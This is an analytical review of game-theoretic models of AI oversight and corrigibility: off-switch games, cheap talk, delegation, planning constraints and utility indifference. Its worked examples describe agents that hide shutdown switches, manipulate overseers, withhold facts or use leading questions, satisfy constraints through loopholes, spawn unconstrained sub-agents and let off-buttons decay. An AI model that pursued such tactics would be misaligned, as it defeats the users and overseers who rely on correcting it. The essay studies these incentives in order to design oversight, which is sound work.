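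The main guarantee requires the game to be a potential game, meaning that whenever one player alone changes policy, a single quantity called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's own value. If the players take turns changing their policies and end up where they began, the potential returns to its starting value, so the gains and losses to the player moving at each step must add up to zero.

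The invitation example provides a simple test. The invitation is worth 2 to the user if nobody checks it and 8 if she does. The assistant receives her payoff, plus b if it decides alone. At the start, the assistant asks and the user trusts.

1. She starts overseeing and gains 6.
2. The assistant starts playing and gains b − 6.
3. She goes back to trusting, which changes nothing because no questions reach her.
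4. The assistant goes back to asking and loses b.

The total is zero, so this is a potential game. With the assistant that fills the calendar and gets 5 for every accepted meeting, the user again gains 6 by overseeing, the assistant gains 1 by starting to play, and the last two changes gain neither of them anything. The total is 7, so this second game is not a potential game.

#### The ask-burden assumption and the proof

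In a potential game, each player's value is the potential, Φ, plus a remainder that the player's own policy cannot affect:

V_agent = Φ + U_agent(human's policy)

V_human = Φ + U_human(agent's policy)

The guarantee also needs what Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, which is that U_human does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing in some state. They reason that answering a question takes effort, so people gain nothing from more questions if the outcomes stay the same.

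Suppose the agent gains 2 by switching from asking to playing while the human's policy stays the same. U_agent is then unchanged, so Φ must have risen by 2. The human's value changes by 2 plus the change in U_human, which is zero or more, so the human gains at least 2. Overman and Bayati repeat this argument to show that a series of such switches, each to the agent's benefit, never makes the human worse off.

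The ask-burden assumption already contains much of this conclusion. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the change in U_human is the human's gain minus the agent's gain. The assumption is that this change is never negative, so the human must gain at least as much as the agent from every switch to playing. If the assistant has a private benefit b above zero, it always gains b more than the user from switching, so the assumption fails even though the game is still a potential game.

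Overman and Bayati describe two designs that satisfy it. The simpler one gives both players the same reward. In the other, overseeing always shuts the system down, asking reduces the human's reward but not the agent's, and the human values the proposed action at least as highly as the agent does. That last requirement excludes the calendar-filler, which values accepting the invitation at 5 when the user values it at 2.

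#### When the conditions hold only roughly

Overman and Bayati also prove two weaker results for payoffs that are close but not identical. The first assumes that the human's total value and the agent's differ by at most δ under any agent policy. If the agent then gains more than 2δ by playing instead of asking, the human gains too. If it gains less, the human may lose, but by at most 2δ. They state the result for potential games, but the argument relies only on the limit on the difference.

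The second result applies when each player's reward at each step consists of a shared part and a private part no larger than κ in either direction. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ for each step. Private rewards can then move a player's total value away from the shared total by at most κ/(1 − γ). Comparing two policies for two players involves four such gaps, so a switch that benefits the agent can cost the human at most

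4κ/(1 − γ)

With κ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the limit on the human's loss is 20. If the whole task is worth 10 to her, this guarantee is useless.

Most of that 20 comes from the length of the task. On a single step with no later effects, she could lose at most 0.2 from the same private rewards. With γ at 0.99, an endless future counts as much as 100 steps at full value, so the limit is 100 times larger. If the task ends after ten steps, the limit is about 1.9. The result is more informative for an agent that books one trip than for one that manages a calendar indefinitely.

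The limit is also less weak than it looks because it covers the combined loss from any number of changes that each benefit the agent, as long as the human's policy stays the same. The two players' values stay close to the shared total throughout, so the human will not lose another 20 with every change.

#### Two experiments

In the first experiment, an agent learned an efficient route across a simulated grid, and Overman and Bayati then covered parts of the grid with lava. The control layer's agent and a simulated overseer next learned separately by trial and error, with a shared reward that penalised entering lava, asking and overseeing. The overseer didn't know the destination and could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. Safety violations were frequent at first but fell to zero. The two learners asked and oversaw often at first, but by the end did so mainly when the agent was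 about to enter lava. The agent still reached its destination.

Overman and Bayati repeated the experiment with slightly different payoffs. The agent alone lost 0.05 each time it asked, and the overseer alone lost 0.5 each time it oversaw. Both still lost 50 for each violation. Violations again fell to zero, with the agent asking at about 40 per cent of steps and the overseer stepping in at about 32 per cent.

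This is their only test of divergent payoffs, and the payoffs differ only slightly. The agent saves 0.05 by not asking and risks a loss a thousand times as large, so by the private-benefit calculation, it would ask at the edge of the lava even if it saved far more. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the formal limit allows a loss of 200, equal to four violations, so the success could not be predicted from that limit. The experiment shows that two learners can coordinate when their payoffs nearly agree, but it doesn't show how far the payoffs can diverge before coordination fails.

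The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tasks for AI agents that use software tools. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned separately, one as the agent and the other as a stand-in for the human. In one scenario, a user hosting a party wants her smart lock to admit everyone she invited by email. She doesn't specify which emails count as invitations or when the access should end. Acting without a check on the first point carries an 80 per cent chance of a penalty of 40, and acting without a check on the second carries a 75 per cent chance of the same penalty.

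Asking carries a penalty of 3, overseeing carries another penalty of 3, and completing the task earns 30. Never asking is worth −32 on average, and asking at every step is worth about −18. Asking only at the two risky points does best, with a value of about 21 according to the paper. That figure appears to leave out half the penalties and the chance that a check ends the task early. Including them lowers the value to about 11 but doesn't change the ranking.

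Over ten successful training runs, the agent asked at an average of 99.2 per cent of risky steps and the stand-in oversaw 99.8 per cent. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9 and 2.7 per cent. Both models had started at about 85 per cent on risky steps and 40 to 50 per cent on safe ones, because their instructions already told them to ask or oversee when a task was unclear or an action risky. Training therefore mostly taught them to ask and oversee less often at safe steps. Every check in the simulation led to a safe result, so the stand-in never had to work out the right correction. Both models also received the same reward throughout, so the experiment tested coordination rather than divergent goals.

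#### Assuming alignment or creating it

A critic could say that the guarantee assumes alignment, since the designer gives both players the same reward. Overman and Bayati reply that they treat the conditions as "specifications for the oversight interface", which a designer has to meet by choosing suitable costs and penalties. They don't expect the conditions to hold naturally.

The reply is reasonable for the control layer, in the sense that the design creates alignment there instead of assuming it throughout the system. The system underneath can have almost any goal, and the designer need not change that goal or even know it. The policy that walked through lava, for instance, did not take lava into account. The designer does need a separate component with a reward simple enough to write down, consisting of a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing.

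It succeeds only if the trained component actually pursues that reward, including in situations it did not meet in training. The penalty must also be large enough. Overman and Bayati prove that the best joint policy is completely safe if

penalty > (cost of asking + cost of overseeing) / ((1 − γ)η)

where η is the smallest chance of a violation under any unsafe policy. In the 2025 version of the gridworld, asking cost 0.1, overseeing cost 0.05 and γ was 0.99, so the penalty had to exceed 15/η. The penalty of 50 used there is enough if every unsafe policy has more than a 30 per cent chance of a violation. If some unsafe policy has only a 10 per cent chance, the theorem requires a penalty above 150.

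If the control layer plays when it should ask, the human cannot correct it. Overman and Bayati designed the game for what they call passive loss of control, in which people trust a system too much or have too many decisions to check. They did not design it for agents that try to subvert oversight. In their game, the underlying system follows a fixed policy and cannot adapt to the control layer. A strategic system could look for harmful actions that the layer treats as safe.

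#### Agents in conflict with each other

Payoffs can also diverge between agents that answer to the same person. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two agents, each of which can choose between two actions or let a human choose for it. Even when the agents thought their interests might conflict, both deferred with some probability. In some cases an agent deferred more often as the human became less rational.

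The payoffs make deference look more robust than it is. In the game that represents conflict, the two agents' payoffs add up to 5 in every outcome, so one can receive 4 only if the other receives 1. Yet if both defer to a human they believe to be rational, the model assigns each a payoff of 4. No decision by the human could give both agents 4, so the result is poor evidence that agents in real conflict would both accept supervision.

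### Human override as a cost

Clark argues that an agent whose goal closely matches human welfare will not necessarily be willing to be overruled. If an agent doesn't expect human intervention to correct its mistakes, the possibility of being overruled lowers what it can expect to achieve, whatever its goal is.

This gives the agent a reason to reduce the chance of intervention, but it won't necessarily try. In Clark's analysis, it can also comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge or remove their power, and the best choice depends on what it would give up and risk with each. The assistant that would keep 100 meetings if left running has a one-in-ten chance of being turned off, and it could hide the off setting by giving up one meeting. If discovery means certain shutdown before it keeps any meetings, hiding the setting is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery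 is below about 9 per cent. Nobody has measured these quantities for advanced systems, so the argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not what such a system would choose.

Clark's most original point is that an agent that correctly aims at human welfare may have a reason to manipulate the few people who can overrule it, even though it has no reason to destroy humanity. Clark supposes that about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people hold this power, all of them in laboratories and regulatory bodies. If manipulation destroyed all of their welfare and nobody else's, total welfare would fall by about 2.5 parts in a million. The agent's goal therefore deters manipulation only if the agent expects to gain less than that from it.

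The calculation depends on several choices that Clark states. It adds up welfare person by person, counts a loss only for the people whom the agent manipulates, and sets the value of everything the agent could achieve equal to the population's total welfare. An agent whose work affects a very small share of human welfare could not gain enough to outweigh the loss. The argument also does not apply if the agent's goal forbids manipulation outright, or if everyone is worse off when nobody can hold the agent to account. It is strongest against a goal that counts people's welfare but leaves out their interest in staying in control. An agent with such a goal might make almost every ordinary decision as its users would, so tests on those decisions would show little divergence.

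Clark concedes that the weakest premise is that human interventions give the agent no useful information. People often intervene for reasons that bear on what the agent should do. An agent that is uncertain of its goal prefers to defer to them if its uncertainty is well calibrated and the humans are rational. Even an agent that is certain of its goal may want people to catch its mistakes in pursuing it.

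Many agents could fall between these cases. Suppose a shutdown lowers the assistant's utility by 100 when it is unnecessary by the assistant's own standard, and raises it by 300 when it prevents an error. The assistant is better off with a working off switch if more than a quarter of shutdowns prevent errors. The share that prevent errors shrinks as the assistant's goal moves away from the user's, because a shutdown that the user orders to correct the goal itself counts as unnecessary by the assistant's standard.

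## What the agent tells its human and what it keeps back

A human who has to decide whether to stop an agent often depends on that agent for the facts. When the calendar assistant asks whether to keep a meeting, it also describes the meeting, lists the alternatives and perhaps says how sure it is of its opinion. The user may know nothing else. A handover therefore gives her information as well as authority. Mirsky and colleagues point out that it achieves little if she lacks the context, time or expertise to decide.

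Models of adjustable autonomy account for uncertainty in these reports but not for dishonesty. In Scerri and colleagues' formula, the quality of the user's decision doesn't depend on what the agent tells her. For the user at her desk, that quality was 10, so asking her was worth 7.5 after subtracting 2.5 for the wait, compared with 6 if the assistant decided alone. If she instead relies on a summary from the assistant that leaves something out, and is right only four times in five as a result, her decision quality falls to 6 and asking her is worth 3.5. Asking her is better than letting the assistant decide alone only if the summary is good enough for her to be right more than 92.5 per cent of the time.

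### The same payoff but different knowledge

In the original off-switch game, the robot knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* keeps the shared payoff and the robot's three moves but gives each side only a partial view of the situation. It looks for the pair of policies, one for each side, that earns the highest average payoff.

In the paper's main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a script written for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the script is worth 0.

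| | Legacy script | Modern script |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the script from its question. She refuses on version 1.0, where agreeing would lose her 1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it would gain her 2 on average. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy scripts without asking and asks only about modern ones, which raises the average payoff to 1.75. Running a legacy script gains 1 on average. If asked, the user would refuse it on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it fails. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass the user, even though she is perfectly rational and they share the same payoff.

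This happens only because the assistant can't tell her which script it has. If it could label the script "legacy" or "modern", she would decide correctly in all four cases, the average would rise to 2, and the assistant could always ask. The paper proves that an agent loses nothing by always deferring if it can pass on everything it has observed. The same is true if the human already knows everything relevant that the agent knows, as in the original game. If instead the agent knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to ask.

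### When better information leads to fewer questions

Even given these results, an agent does not always defer more as its human learns more, or as the agent itself learns less. The paper has a counterexample for each case. In the first, the user has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the script is of type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| | Script A | Script B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
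| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, her best policy is to refuse on any version 1 and agree on version 2. The assistant should then always ask, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, she can agree to script B on version 1.1 and refuse it on version 1.0. Those answers would be wrong for script A, so the assistant runs A without asking and asks only about B. The average payoff rises to about 1.33, although the assistant asks half as often.

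*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* also describes a bug-fixing assistant whose user is equally likely to be a novice or an expert. A novice gains 2, 3 or 4 from an attempted fix if the code has few, some or many bugs, respectively. An expert loses 4 if there are few, loses 1 if there are some, and gains 2 if there are many. An assistant that can tell all three levels apart should ask unless there are many bugs. One that can't distinguish "some" from "many" should ask only when there are few and otherwise go ahead, because a fix in those other two cases is worth 2 on average. The less informed assistant asks in one-third of cases instead of two-thirds, and the average payoff falls from 1.83 to 1.67.

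A wider channel for messages can have a similar effect. In another of the paper's examples, an agent that can send no messages always defers. If it can send either of two messages, the best payoff rises from 7.5 to 9.75, and the agent can achieve it while deferring as rarely as the example's designer likes. (As printed, the example has a tie, because an agent that always defers and uses one message for two different situations also gets 9.75. A small increase in one payoff breaks the tie.)

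Better information or more messages never lower the best payoff the two sides can reach together, so none of this is a reason to keep the human ignorant. But it is another reason not to judge oversight by counting an agent's questions. The paper leaves open whether such cases are common in practice. According to the paper, lost deference can also matter even when the payoff rises, because the payoff function may leave out some of what the human wants.

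### Questions as warnings

Under the best pair of policies in the first file-deletion example, a user who knows the assistant's policy can conclude from being asked that the script is modern. Real users may not reason this way. The paper cites experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand thought only one or two steps ahead about other players.

More information can harm a user who ignores what a question implies. Suppose that on her version of the system one script gains 3 and another loses 2, and the assistant asks only about the harmful one. She may refuse if she doesn't know her version, because such scripts do damage on most versions. But if she learns it, she sees an average gain of 0.5 and agrees to the script that loses 2. An assistant that shares her payoff would therefore prefer her not to know.

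Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a case where the human gets no warning. A warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the floor operator can't see. The move is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance it isn't. The move's expected value to her is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100. The robot expects her to agree, so it doesn't ask, and the load will probably fall.

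If the robot and the operator both understand a question to mean that the robot has found a fault, the operator will stop it, so asking loses 100 but prevents a loss of 840. The robot isn't certain that this operator minds dropped loads more than delays, but it should ask as long as the chance that she does is above 100/840, or about 12 per cent. The frequency of faults no longer matters. An operator who doesn't take the question as a sign of a fault will step in only if she already thinks the chance of one is above about 34 per cent.

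She may learn from experience. In Tong's example, a faulty shelf causes a toppled stack or a dropped item nine times in ten, so one accident will usually teach her. The robot can also ask each time it finds a fault until she understands. This wastes the first question but may save the second load.

Tong suggests designing the interface so that the agent's questions are rare enough to be informative. Requiring the agent to always ask makes its questions uninformative, unless it can also report what it has seen. The human can safely treat a question as a warning only if the agent is asking for the reason she supposes. An agent with different interests could ask a question to make her refuse something that would have been good for her.

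### When the agent gains from a misleading report

The assistant that gets 5 for every accepted meeting did worse by asking its user because she could judge each invitation herself. If she has only the assistant's description to go on, the assistant will describe every meeting, good or bad, in whatever way makes her accept. A user who understands these incentives therefore learns nothing from the description. She still accepts because the average invitation is worth 2 to her, so her approval no longer protects her from bad meetings.

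Many conflicts of interest are milder than this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much a better-informed party will reveal to someone who then makes a decision affecting them both. Economists call the messages in this model cheap talk because sending them carries no direct penalty and commits nobody to anything.

Suppose a user has to decide how much of tomorrow to set aside for a task. The right amount for her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 day, and only the assistant, which has read the files, knows it. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the time set aside and the time it prefers. The user knows that the assistant always prefers 0.1 of a day more than is best for her. This extra 0.1 is the assistant's bias, b.

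The user can't rely on the agent to report exact figures if it wants a higher figure than she does. If she believed every report, the agent would report 0.6 for a task that needs 0.5. If she learned to subtract 0.1, it would report 0.7 so that she still arrived at 0.6. Sobel and Crawford show that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the agent reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

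With a bias of 0.1, the most informative report distinguishes two ranges, below 0.3 and above 0.3. The user then sets aside the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65 of a day. If the task needs exactly 0.3 of a day, the assistant would like 0.4, which is equally far from both. It prefers 0.15 for shorter tasks and 0.65 for longer ones, so it has no reason to misreport. The user's average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. With no report, she would set aside half a day and her average loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083.

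As the bias grows, the lower range shrinks. At 0.25 it disappears, and the user should then believe nothing the assistant says. This limit applies to a single message. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) found in *Straight Talk* that longer conversations can improve the outcome for biases between 0.125 and about 0.35.

### Delegation against communication

The user could also let the assistant set the time. It would always choose 0.1 of a day too much, and her loss would be 0.1² = 0.01, a third of what she loses by asking for a report and then deciding. Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a principal should prefer delegation to communication as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with her uncertainty.

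| Bias | Delegate | Best single report | Decide without a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.27 | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.35 | 0.123 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Delegation is better than a single report at every bias below 0.25, where informative reports are possible. It remains better than deciding without a report until b² reaches 1/12, at a bias of about 0.29. Its relative advantage is greatest when the bias is small, because even a slightly biased agent can't give an exact report that the user should believe, and she loses much more from a vague report than she would from letting the agent decide.

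A mildly biased agent that knows more than its user can therefore deserve more authority, although the natural precaution is for the user to keep the decision and treat the agent as an adviser. The agent benefits too, because its loss is zero if it decides and about 0.041 if it only advises.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. An agent that expects a veto has a reason to propose what the principal will accept instead of what it thinks best. The human in the off-switch game holds such a veto. However, *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* describes a model in which a veto is better than delegation at any feasible level of conflict. This holds only if the veto leads the agent to drop poor proposals it would otherwise have carried out, and if such proposals are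 likely enough.

### What the case for delegation needs

To decide whether to delegate, the user must know how biased her own assistant is, not just the average bias. Suppose nine assistants in ten have no bias and the tenth wants an extra day for every task. The average bias is 0.1, but the average loss from delegating to an assistant picked at random is also 0.1. That is ten times the loss when every assistant has a bias of 0.1, and worse than deciding without a report. If the other assistants have a bias of 0.1 instead of none, delegating is better than deciding without a report only if fewer than about 7 per cent of assistants want the extra day. A user who doesn't know how training has affected her assistant's goals is in the same position as one who picks an assistant at random.

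The amount at stake must also be limited. In the model, the agent only chooses one number, and the harm it does is the square of its bias. Delegating to a real agent may also let it do something irreversible. At a bias of 0.1, the user's loss is about 0.021 lower with delegation than with a report. If the possible disaster would mean a loss of 100, delegation is worse than a report when the chance that it leads to the disaster is more than about one in 4,800.

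The comparison also assumes that nobody can check what the agent reports. If the assistant were unable to lie, the user would set aside the right amount of time herself and lose nothing. The assistant would lose 0.01 instead of the 0.041 it loses when she doubts its word, so it too would prefer to be unable to lie. A cost of lying can help even if it doesn't rule lying out. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) cites a theoretical result that such costs can make communication more informative and more attractive relative to delegation.

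Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof list further cases in which communication can be the better choice. The agent's bias may depend on what it has seen, the agent may see only part of the situation, or the principal may have information of her own. The last case applies to most personal assistants. In the original off-switch game only the human has private knowledge, while in Dessein's comparison only the agent does. Neither model fits a user who knows which meetings matter to her and an assistant that knows which ones clash, so the figures in the table do not settle who should decide.

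#### Managers and workers in a laboratory

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof also tested how people handle this choice. In their experiment, a manager and a worker had to settle on one of three projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. Both preferred the same project in three situations, but their preferences were opposed in the fourth. The researchers varied how likely the fourth was. The manager could hear a message and then decide, or could delegate the choice, with or without ruling out some projects.

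Managers who delegated left workers fewer options when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. But whether managers chose delegation or communication was not clearly related to the degree of conflict. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests agreed with their manager's and distorted it when they didn't. Their messages were more informative than the simplest equilibrium predictions. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest share of credulous managers could explain this, because such managers give strategic workers a reason to keep honest messages meaningful.

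Some of the human subjects may have disliked lying, and a trained agent may not share that dislike. The pattern still matters to anyone who judges an agent by its record. If interests conflict in one decision out of 20, an agent that lies only in those cases will be truthful 95 per cent of the time, but its false reports will all concern the decisions where its user most needed the truth.

### Manipulation

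An agent can also mislead its user without saying anything false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older group of models in which agents may withhold facts but can't falsify them. These models describe selective disclosure well, as long as the user knows what the agent is likely to have found out.

Accepting the invitation is worth 10 to the user four times in five and −30 otherwise, when we assume it clashes with something in a shared diary. The assistant wants her to accept, so it shows her the diary if there is no clash and otherwise doesn't mention it. If she knows that the assistant has access to the diary half the time, its silence raises the chance of a clash from 20 to 33 per cent, and she should refuse. If she believes that it has access only one time in ten, its silence raises the chance to 22 per cent, and she accepts. An assistant that always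 has access can exploit this second belief to hide every clash.

Framing is harder to represent. In a cheap-talk model, a message's meaning depends only on when the agent sends it, so "Shall I keep this meeting?" and "Shall I cancel this meeting?" would have the same effect on a rational user if the assistant asked them in the same circumstances. Off-switch models with a fallible human can include framing indirectly, by letting her error rates depend on the wording.

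For example, suppose a neutral question leads the user to refuse one in ten good meetings and accept one in ten bad ones. Asking is then worth 6.6 to her. A leading question makes her accept every good meeting and six in ten bad ones, which reduces the value of asking to 4.4. The assistant that gets 5 for each accepted meeting expects 3.7 from the neutral question and 4.6 from the leading one, so it will choose the leading one. The calculation is easy once somebody has measured the error rates, but the models don't predict how wording changes those rates. Tone matters too. Mirsky and colleagues note that language-model agents can sound confident, warm and empathetic whether or not they are competent, and that users may rely on errors stated confidently.

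All of these models assume the human's preferences are settled before the agent acts, so they can't represent an agent that changes what she wants. Suppose the assistant spends a year gradually filling her Friday afternoons until she no longer minds. At first she refused one invitation in five, and asking her was worth 4 to the assistant. Now she refuses none, and asking is worth 5, the same as accepting without asking. The assistant no longer has a reason to avoid asking her, so it will defer to her and pass a test of whether it accepts correction, although its goal hasn't changed.

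Whether she is worse off depends on whether her earlier or her later preferences should count, and the payoff function doesn't determine which. Even an assistant that shares her payoff could have this incentive if designers measure that payoff by how satisfied she is afterwards. The agent might also influence how much she hands over to it in future. Mirsky and colleagues cite research on emotional manipulation by AI companions, and long-term evidence that people who choose to use chatbots more also become more dependent on them. That evidence doesn't establish that the chatbots' design caused the dependence, since people already becoming dependent may have used them more. Transfer-of-control models also have no term for a change in the user that makes her easier to satisfy.

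## Limits set by users and designs that do not need a shared payoff

Some users of Electric Elves wanted to settle certain questions in advance instead of leaving them to their Friday proxies. A user might know that she always answers when she is in her office, but she probably could not express that as a change to Friday's reward function or its table of probabilities. Scerri and colleagues therefore gave users a tool for listing what Friday must always or never do. Such a limit could protect a user even from an agent with different goals, if the agent cannot plan a way around it.

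### Constraints inside the agent's plan

The tool allowed four types of constraint, each with a meaning in terms of probability.

| Constraint | What the plan must guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The chance of ever reaching the state is 0 | A meeting that starts at noon |
| Forbidden action | The chance of ever reaching the state and taking the action there is 0 | Deciding without the user when she is in her office at the time of the meeting |
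| Required state | The chance of eventually reaching the state is 1 | Everyone invited knows whether the meeting will take place |
| Required action | The chance of reaching the state and taking the action there is 1 | Asking the user on the morning of the meeting |

Users did forbid meetings at lunchtime and independent decisions in certain situations. The examples of required states and actions are invented.

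A constraint can rule out actions long before the situation it describes. Suppose a user forbids meetings at noon, and also forbids Friday to cancel a meeting or start it without her. A meeting is due to start at 11.45, she hasn't arrived, and it is too late to postpone it by more than 15 minutes. Her constraints forbid everything Friday could do, so the planner treats the situation itself as forbidden, along with any earlier action that might lead to it. At 11.15, for example, if there is any chance that she won't reply, Friday may not wait for her reply and has to move the meeting to the afternoon.

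The planner scores each course of action on whether it could ever break a prohibition, which requirements it is certain to meet, and its expected utility. It compares the scores in that order, so no amount of expected utility makes up for a broken prohibition. Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent following the resulting plan has no chance of breaking a prohibition if and only if the planner has marked its starting state as safe. But the first score is only a yes or a no. If a user's prohibitions are so strict that every option might break one, the planner treats a 1 per cent risk the same as a 99 per cent risk and chooses using the other two scores.

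#### Safe and tidy agents

This work responded to *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), which urged researchers to find credible ways of stopping agents from doing harm while they follow orders. In one example, a user tells a software agent to reduce disk use below 90 per cent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files. A full utility function could cover such cases, but the planner might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint that need less computation. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that no step may make false, such as every file having a backup on tape. A "restore" constraint names a condition that the agent must put back by the time it finishes, such as old files being compressed. Dont-disturb constraints take priority over the user's orders, which take priority over restore constraints.

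If a step threatens a dont-disturb constraint, the planner first checks whether the supposed damage was already there. If it wasn't, the planner can prevent the harmful side effect, make it harmless, or drop the step and look for another. In the disk example, the agent can delete a file only after copying it to tape.

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows the initial state of the world completely and correctly, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result. Pynadath and Tambe (2001), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, responded with the four types of constraint and the algorithm that enforces them. They used Markov decision processes, so an action could have several possible outcomes, but the planner still needed a correct list of them.

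#### A misaligned agent under the same constraints

The proof does not depend on where the reward comes from. It holds for the assistant that fills the calendar as well as for Friday, so these constraints do not require a shared payoff. They do require that the planner containing them controls what the agent does and describes the world correctly. If the assistant passes the job to a second program without the constraints, or records that the user is away when she is at her desk, it can formally satisfy every constraint while ignoring her. The guarantee therefore still assumes that the agent complies and, where the agent supplies its own description of the situation, that it reports truthfully.

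An agent that meets both conditions can still defeat the purpose of a constraint. Suppose the user reviews her calendar at five o'clock and, for any invitation still open then, forbids every action except asking her about it. The assistant still gains more by accepting an invitation on its own than by asking, so it accepts every invitation by 4:59. No invitation is ever open at five, so the assistant never violates the constraint. The algorithm allows this because avoiding a state is a legitimate way to satisfy a prohibition that applies only in that state.

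A required action closes the gap only if some plan is certain to fulfil it. The user could require the assistant to keep the invitation open until five o'clock and then ask her, but if the organiser might withdraw it before five, no plan can guarantee this, and the requirement no longer affects the planner's choice. The user would do better to forbid the assistant to accept any invitation she has not approved, at any time of day. The assistant could still choose when to ask her and how to word the question.

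#### Limits enforced outside the agent

The user could instead have her calendar server reject any new meeting unless she confirms it on her phone. This limit does not depend on the assistant's planner or on its description of the world. But it covers only what passes through the server, so the assistant might still email the organiser to say that she will attend.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) includes the same distinction in a model of shutdown, representing the agent's decision to obey separately from the shutdown itself. Someone who pulls the plug can shut the agent down whatever it decides. An agent may also decide to obey but fail to shut down fully because it has already created other agents that keep running.

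An agent can prepare for constraints inside its plan, as when it copies a file to tape before deleting it. A server that only refuses deletions would leave the disk full. But a server can log every attempt it blocks, so the user can see what the assistant tried to do, while a planner discards forbidden plans before anyone sees them. This advantage of outside limits matters more with a misaligned agent.

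### Obeying an interruption and influencing whether it comes

Carey and Everitt use the example of a chatbot that its developers trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. When a user asks to stop, the chatbot could open a new window and continue. Even if it obeyed every request to stop, it could still steer the conversation so that the user never makes one.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, illustrates obedience with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog prefers to eat it until its owner says to drop it, and then prefers to drop it. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running until it is asked to stop, and then prefer to stop. Thorstad adds, in line with the off-switch game, that an agent that cares about people's preferences should treat an urgent shutdown request as evidence of danger. A dog that lacks this concern might still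 learn to eat where its owner can't see, even if it obeys every command.

Designers also disagree about whether an agent may bring about its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues wanted agents that neither prevent nor provoke the shutdown command. Thorstad drops the ban on provoking it, because an agent that notices it is about to cause a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to turn it off.

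### Compensating the agent for being stopped

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Soares and colleagues analysed it as an answer to the shutdown problem. The designers start with any utility function, which need not match anyone's real preferences. They add a term that applies if somebody presses the button, set so that shutting down gives the agent as much utility as it would have expected from continuing.

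In the earlier example, hiding the button made shutdown less likely but lowered the value of the agent's work from 10 to 9. With the compensating reward, the agent gets 10 if it leaves the button alone, whether or not anyone presses it, and 9 if it hides the button. If the work later becomes worth 30, the reward also rises to 30, so the designers do not have to recalculate it.

Even without a shared payoff, this design removes the agent's incentive to spend effort on influencing the button. It also removes any gain from keeping control, as long as the compensation is exact. The agent complies because part of its payoff rewards shutting down once somebody has pressed the button, but nothing gives it a reason to be truthful.

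The main objection is that an indifferent agent has no reason to maintain the shutdown button either. Suppose maintaining it lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. The agent expects a utility of 10 if it lets the button decay and 9.9 if it maintains it, so it lets the button decay. Carey and Everitt list related failures. The agent need not make sure that it receives the correct instruction, and it may build other agents that ignore the button. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered do not prevent the last of these failures.

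The size of the payment also depends on when the agent calculates it. Carey tested a version that based the payment on what the agent would expect once it reached the point where someone can stop it. This version failed when a detour around the button was slightly better for the agent. Carey suggests basing the payment instead on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

A later variant, causal indifference, answers part of the objection. The agent evaluates its plans as if something it can't influence, such as a coin toss, set the instruction. It then gains nothing by influencing the button, but it has a reason to prepare for both results. If a working shutdown mechanism is worth 1 when a fair coin lands on "stop", maintaining it adds 0.5 on average and reduces the plan's value by only 0.1. But as Carey and Everitt point out, this agent still has no incentive to inform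 the human properly. Telling her about a fault that would make her press the button has no effect on the coin.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies agents that learn by trial and error while people sometimes interrupt them. Carey and Everitt class Orseau and Armstrong's method as a variant of utility indifference for a series of decisions. In the 2016 paper's example, a warehouse robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors, but when it rains somebody has to bring it back in. The robot may learn from these interruptions that going outside is a poor choice, and it may also learn to avoid the person who interrupts it.

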